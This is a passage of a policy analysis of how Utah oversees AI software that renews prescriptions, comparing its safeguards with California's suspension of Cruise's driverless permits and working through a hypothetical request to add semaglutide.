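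### Closed lists

A closed list names what the software may do and rules out everything else. Doctronic's drug list is one example. Nolla told ASCO AI in Oncology that its software has a similar limit and can only choose from preapproved treatments. Ordinary code can check every request against such a list, so a patient who convinces the chatbot that he needs oxycodone still won't get it.

A list of drugs does not distinguish between patients. Lisinopril is on Doctronic's list whether a patient's kidneys are healthy or failing. A list can also be wrong from the start, as Utah found with butalbital. Shorter lists are easier to get right, and the lists in Utah's renewal pilots range from about 20 to 200 drugs.

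Lists also tend to grow. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that "nothing is excluded forever", though it promises to ask for more evidence where the risk is higher.

### Pass marks and who proposes them

Once a company has handled enough cases to ask for lighter review, it must also meet a pass mark. According to the office's FAQ, missing a benchmark "does not stretch the timeline" but "stops the advance", so a company can't move up just by waiting.

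The FAQ does not explain what happens after the company fails. If the company can keep adding cases until its score passes, it may pass by luck. The state could prevent this by requiring a fresh set of cases after each failure, limiting the number of attempts, and asking what the company has changed.

Applicants also help set the benchmarks they must meet. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, a list of questions for applicants, asks them to outline the benchmarks for moving between phases and the procedure for moving back. The office and the licensing agency must approve the benchmarks, with advice from clinical reviewers. Starting with the company's suggestion is sensible because the company knows its product best, but it also knows which tests the product will pass. Nolla reported that clinicians had already agreed with more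 than 96% of its software's treatment recommendations, and its pass mark is 95%. It is unclear who suggested that pass mark, and it may be reasonable, but it gives Nolla little reason to improve. Outside clinicians could instead write down a pass mark before they see the company's.

The choice of benchmark matters as much as the required score. One of the benchmarks in Doctronic's proposal is the share of requests that the software approves. A state minimum for that share would create an incentive to approve doubtful cases.

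According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the office generally accepts concrete commitments to add features and safeguards later, so some safeguards may not exist when the state signs an agreement. This is risky unless the company must deliver what it promised before doctors stop checking cases in advance.

### Expiry dates and extensions

An expiry date works even if everyone neglects the pilot, because the permission ends unless the office renews it. The safeguard is weakest when the office decides whether to extend the permission.

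Under *Utah Admin. Code R166-72-7* (2024), the office may consider whether the company's participation has benefited the state's learning program, whether the state would learn more from an extension, any proposed or imminent AI law, and anything else relevant. Safety is surely relevant, but the rule does not list it. A pilot with worrying results could even look like a good candidate for extension, since the state would have more to learn from it.

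The timing also favours the company. It submits an annual report on the pilot's safety and benefits by the end of the eleventh month, and can request an extension in the same document. The fullest account of whether the pilot worked may therefore be part of the company's request to continue it, and the office has about a month to check that account. An outside evaluation delivered in the ninth month would give the office something to compare with the company's report.

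### Automatic return to full review

If a severe adverse event occurs in Nolla's pilot, doctors must again approve every prescription in advance. Doctronic's signed contract has no such automatic step. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office may ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement ends if the plan is inadequate. The office can also step in sooner, but it has to decide to do so.

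An automatic rule avoids that delay, but it needs a good trigger. A hospital admission would set off Nolla's rule, but a slow fall in agreement from 98% to 93% might not. A minimum monthly score would catch that decline. The company also has a reason to conclude that a patient's illness was unrelated to its software, because it loses the lighter review if it reports a severe event. Reports from hospitals and pharmacists should therefore also be able to trigger the return.

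The company must also have enough doctors to return to full review. Suppose it handles 1,000 renewals a day and employs only enough doctors to review a sample of 50. If full review resumes overnight, 950 patients a day will join a queue, and some will run out of tablets. The state could cap the number of patients, which the statute allows, or require the company to keep doctors on call.

### Company reports and outside evaluators

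Doctronic supplies most of the information the state uses to judge it. Its monthly reports include totals, agreement rates, and excerpts from a random sample of cases. The office says it verifies the key figures, but even accurate figures can mislead if they leave out unfinished requests.

Utah has since added outside checks. The State of Utah slides for the medical board mention third-party validation of Doctronic's data. On 5 October 2026, almost a year after signing the first renewal contract, the state announced a wider group of evaluators. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and other organisations to test tools and report back.

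Privacy rules limit what some evaluators can find. Under Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the company must remove identifying details before it shares individual cases for outside validation. An evaluator could still check whether doctors agreed with the software 95% of the time, but could not look up whether a patient later went to hospital. A public body with lawful access to both the company's records and hospital records would have to match them.

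### Public reports and quiet amendments

The office expects companies to publish a report or announcement every quarter. Each one should give at least the current phase, the date of each advance and the scores that justified it, and a general description of the cases in which a reviewer disagreed with the AI. It should also compare the rate of those disagreements with the rate at which human reviewers disagree with each other. This is a good standard because it would let outsiders spot an advance that the software's performance did not justify.

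The minimum leaves out the number of cases, the number passed to doctors and any harm to patients. Journalists had to obtain Doctronic's reports to learn how few requests its software had completed.

Public reporting is also the best protection against changes that nobody outside the program notices. Nolla's contract, like Doctronic's, allows the office to relax, in writing, the company's general duties on safeguards and reporting. The statute requires the office to report its agreements to a legislative committee each year but sets no deadline for publishing an amendment. Utah could let the office tighten a limit immediately but require it to publish any loosening, with reasons, 30 days before the change takes effect.

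### Approval by a separate body

Someone other than the people who launched a program should approve its expansion. Utah partly does this, because the AI office needs the signature of another agency's head, usually the director of the licensing division. But the office and the division both belong to the Utah Department of Commerce, which announced the Doctronic deal as a "groundbreaking partnership". The department's executive director also appoints the head of the AI office.

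The Utah Department of Commerce told the medical board that it had no interest in any company's finances and wanted only to find the best policy. That is a good answer to a charge of favouritism, but officials can be attached to a policy without profiting from it.

The medical board is more independent of the program. According to Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026), the board argues that it is best placed to judge whether a refill meets the standard of care. However, its doctors belong to a profession whose work the software could take over, so a veto might block useful services. As a compromise, the board could publish its objections before each advance, and the office could be required to answer them. Utah's healthcare AI advisory group also includes a critic from outside the state, Michelle Mello, who criticised the lack of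 an independent evaluation.

### How California reversed Cruise's permits

California also widens authority in stages, through two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test cars with a safety driver, test them without one, or deploy them to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge fares.

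Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, passed each stage. It received a DMV permit for driverless testing in October 2020. In June 2022 the commission let it charge for driverless rides at night in part of San Francisco, with up to 30 cars. On 10 August 2023 the commission voted three to one to let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. City officials had objected, and the fire department had recorded dozens of incidents in which driverless cars got in its way.

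A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October, 11 weeks after the vote, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, stating that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

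The DMV said Cruise had not shown it the part of the video with the dragging, which it learned about from another government agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by the company later found that staff had tried to play it all, but connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. The firm also found that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud.

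Several conditions made the suspension possible. The accident happened on a public street, so it was immediately clear which car was involved. The car had recorded it, and a second agency had the information the DMV lacked. The DMV could also act at once, and it could stop short of a full ban by letting Cruise keep its permit to test with safety drivers.

Utah has some of these conditions. It too can act at once, and full physician review is available as an intermediate option. Doctronic also promised to log every decision, so investigators would have a record to examine.

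Harm from an AI renewal is much harder to detect than harm from an automated car, since a hospital that treats a bleed may not know that software renewed the patient's blood thinner. Companies had to report serious crashes involving automated cars to the federal government, whereas American doctors generally don't have to report drug reactions. Utah could come closer to California's ability to detect harm by regularly matching AI renewals with hospital admissions. Without that, Utah may not learn when it should use its power to revoke an AI system's authority.

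California's stages also did not stop the commission from greatly expanding Cruise's service shortly before the suspension.

### The cost of strict limits

Strict limits can delay a useful service and leave patients with a worse one. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours the sandbox, argues that legal uncertainty discourages clinicians from using new tools even when they appear safe. Without a supervised pilot, a pharmacist who relied on an AI-generated renewal could break professional rules. The state would also lose the chance to measure where the software improves care.

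Doctronic's pilot gives this criticism some support. At the pace of the first nine months of 2026, each of its nine or more groups of drugs would take almost three years to reach 250 renewals, even if patients' requests were spread evenly. The contract allows two years at most, so some groups could never qualify, however well the software performed. Requiring fewer cases for vitamins than for blood thinners would make more sense than requiring 250 for every group.

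Sending more cases to people also helps only if those people respond quickly. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that urgent reviews at Legion are supposed to reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. If the company counts eight-hour days, that is three working days.

California's experience supports targeted limits. The state suspended Cruise's permits but left Waymo's in place, and studies by Waymo's researchers have since reported that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Suspending every driverless car because of Cruise would probably have led to more injuries. Regulators should therefore measure human performance too, and remove a limit if it causes more harm than it prevents. But this doesn't justify removing a check before anyone has made that comparison.

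### A request to add semaglutide

Suppose a company's software already renews prescriptions for diabetes tablets in Utah, and doctors review the cases afterwards. The company asks to add semaglutide, a weekly injection for type 2 diabetes, on the same terms. It cites 1,000 tablet renewals with 99% agreement.

The request would add a new drug, semaglutide, and would skip prior review of its renewals. Doctronic's rules might not prevent the second change. Drugs advance in groups, and semaglutide would naturally join the other diabetes drugs. Utah's published rule does not specify whether a drug added to a group that has already advanced must start again. If it doesn't have to, the software could send semaglutide renewals straight to pharmacies before a doctor had checked any of them.

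The state should therefore treat semaglutide as its own group and start with prior review. It might then ask for the following, with illustrative numbers.

| Safeguard | What the company must provide |
|---|---|
| Closed list | A signed amendment naming the drug and doses, limited to patients whose dose has been stable for six months, with hard stops for pregnancy, past pancreatitis and persistent vomiting |
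| Pass mark | At least 98% agreement on 250 semaglutide renewals, and correct refusals in 40 test cases where renewal would be wrong |
| Expiry | An end date no later than that of the existing agreement |
| Return to full review | A trigger for any suspected serious reaction or a monthly agreement rate below 96%, and proof that enough doctors are available |
| Independent evaluation | A review of 100 cases by outside clinicians who see full medical records and contact patients after the supply runs out |
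| Public reporting | The number of requests, renewals, referrals and known harms, published before any advance |
| Separate approval | The licensing division's signature, and a published opinion from the medical board's working group |

Suppose that after five months doctors have agreed with the software on 247 of the 250 renewals, or 98.8%, which is enough to pass. But the software also approved 6 of the 40 test cases. All six described patients with recent shaky spells who also took glipizide, a diabetes tablet that can cause dangerously low blood sugar when combined with semaglutide. Hardly any of the 250 real patients fitted that description, so the agreement rate did not reveal the fault.

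The state refuses the advance. The company adds a rule that sends anyone taking both drugs to a doctor, and the evaluators write 40 new test cases because the company could have tuned its software to pass the old ones. If the software refuses all 40 and the outside review finds no other serious problem, the state can allow retrospective review for patients who take semaglutide without glipizide. In the meantime, patients can still renew through the service with a doctor's approval, so if the doctors respond quickly, the delay mainly costs the company money.
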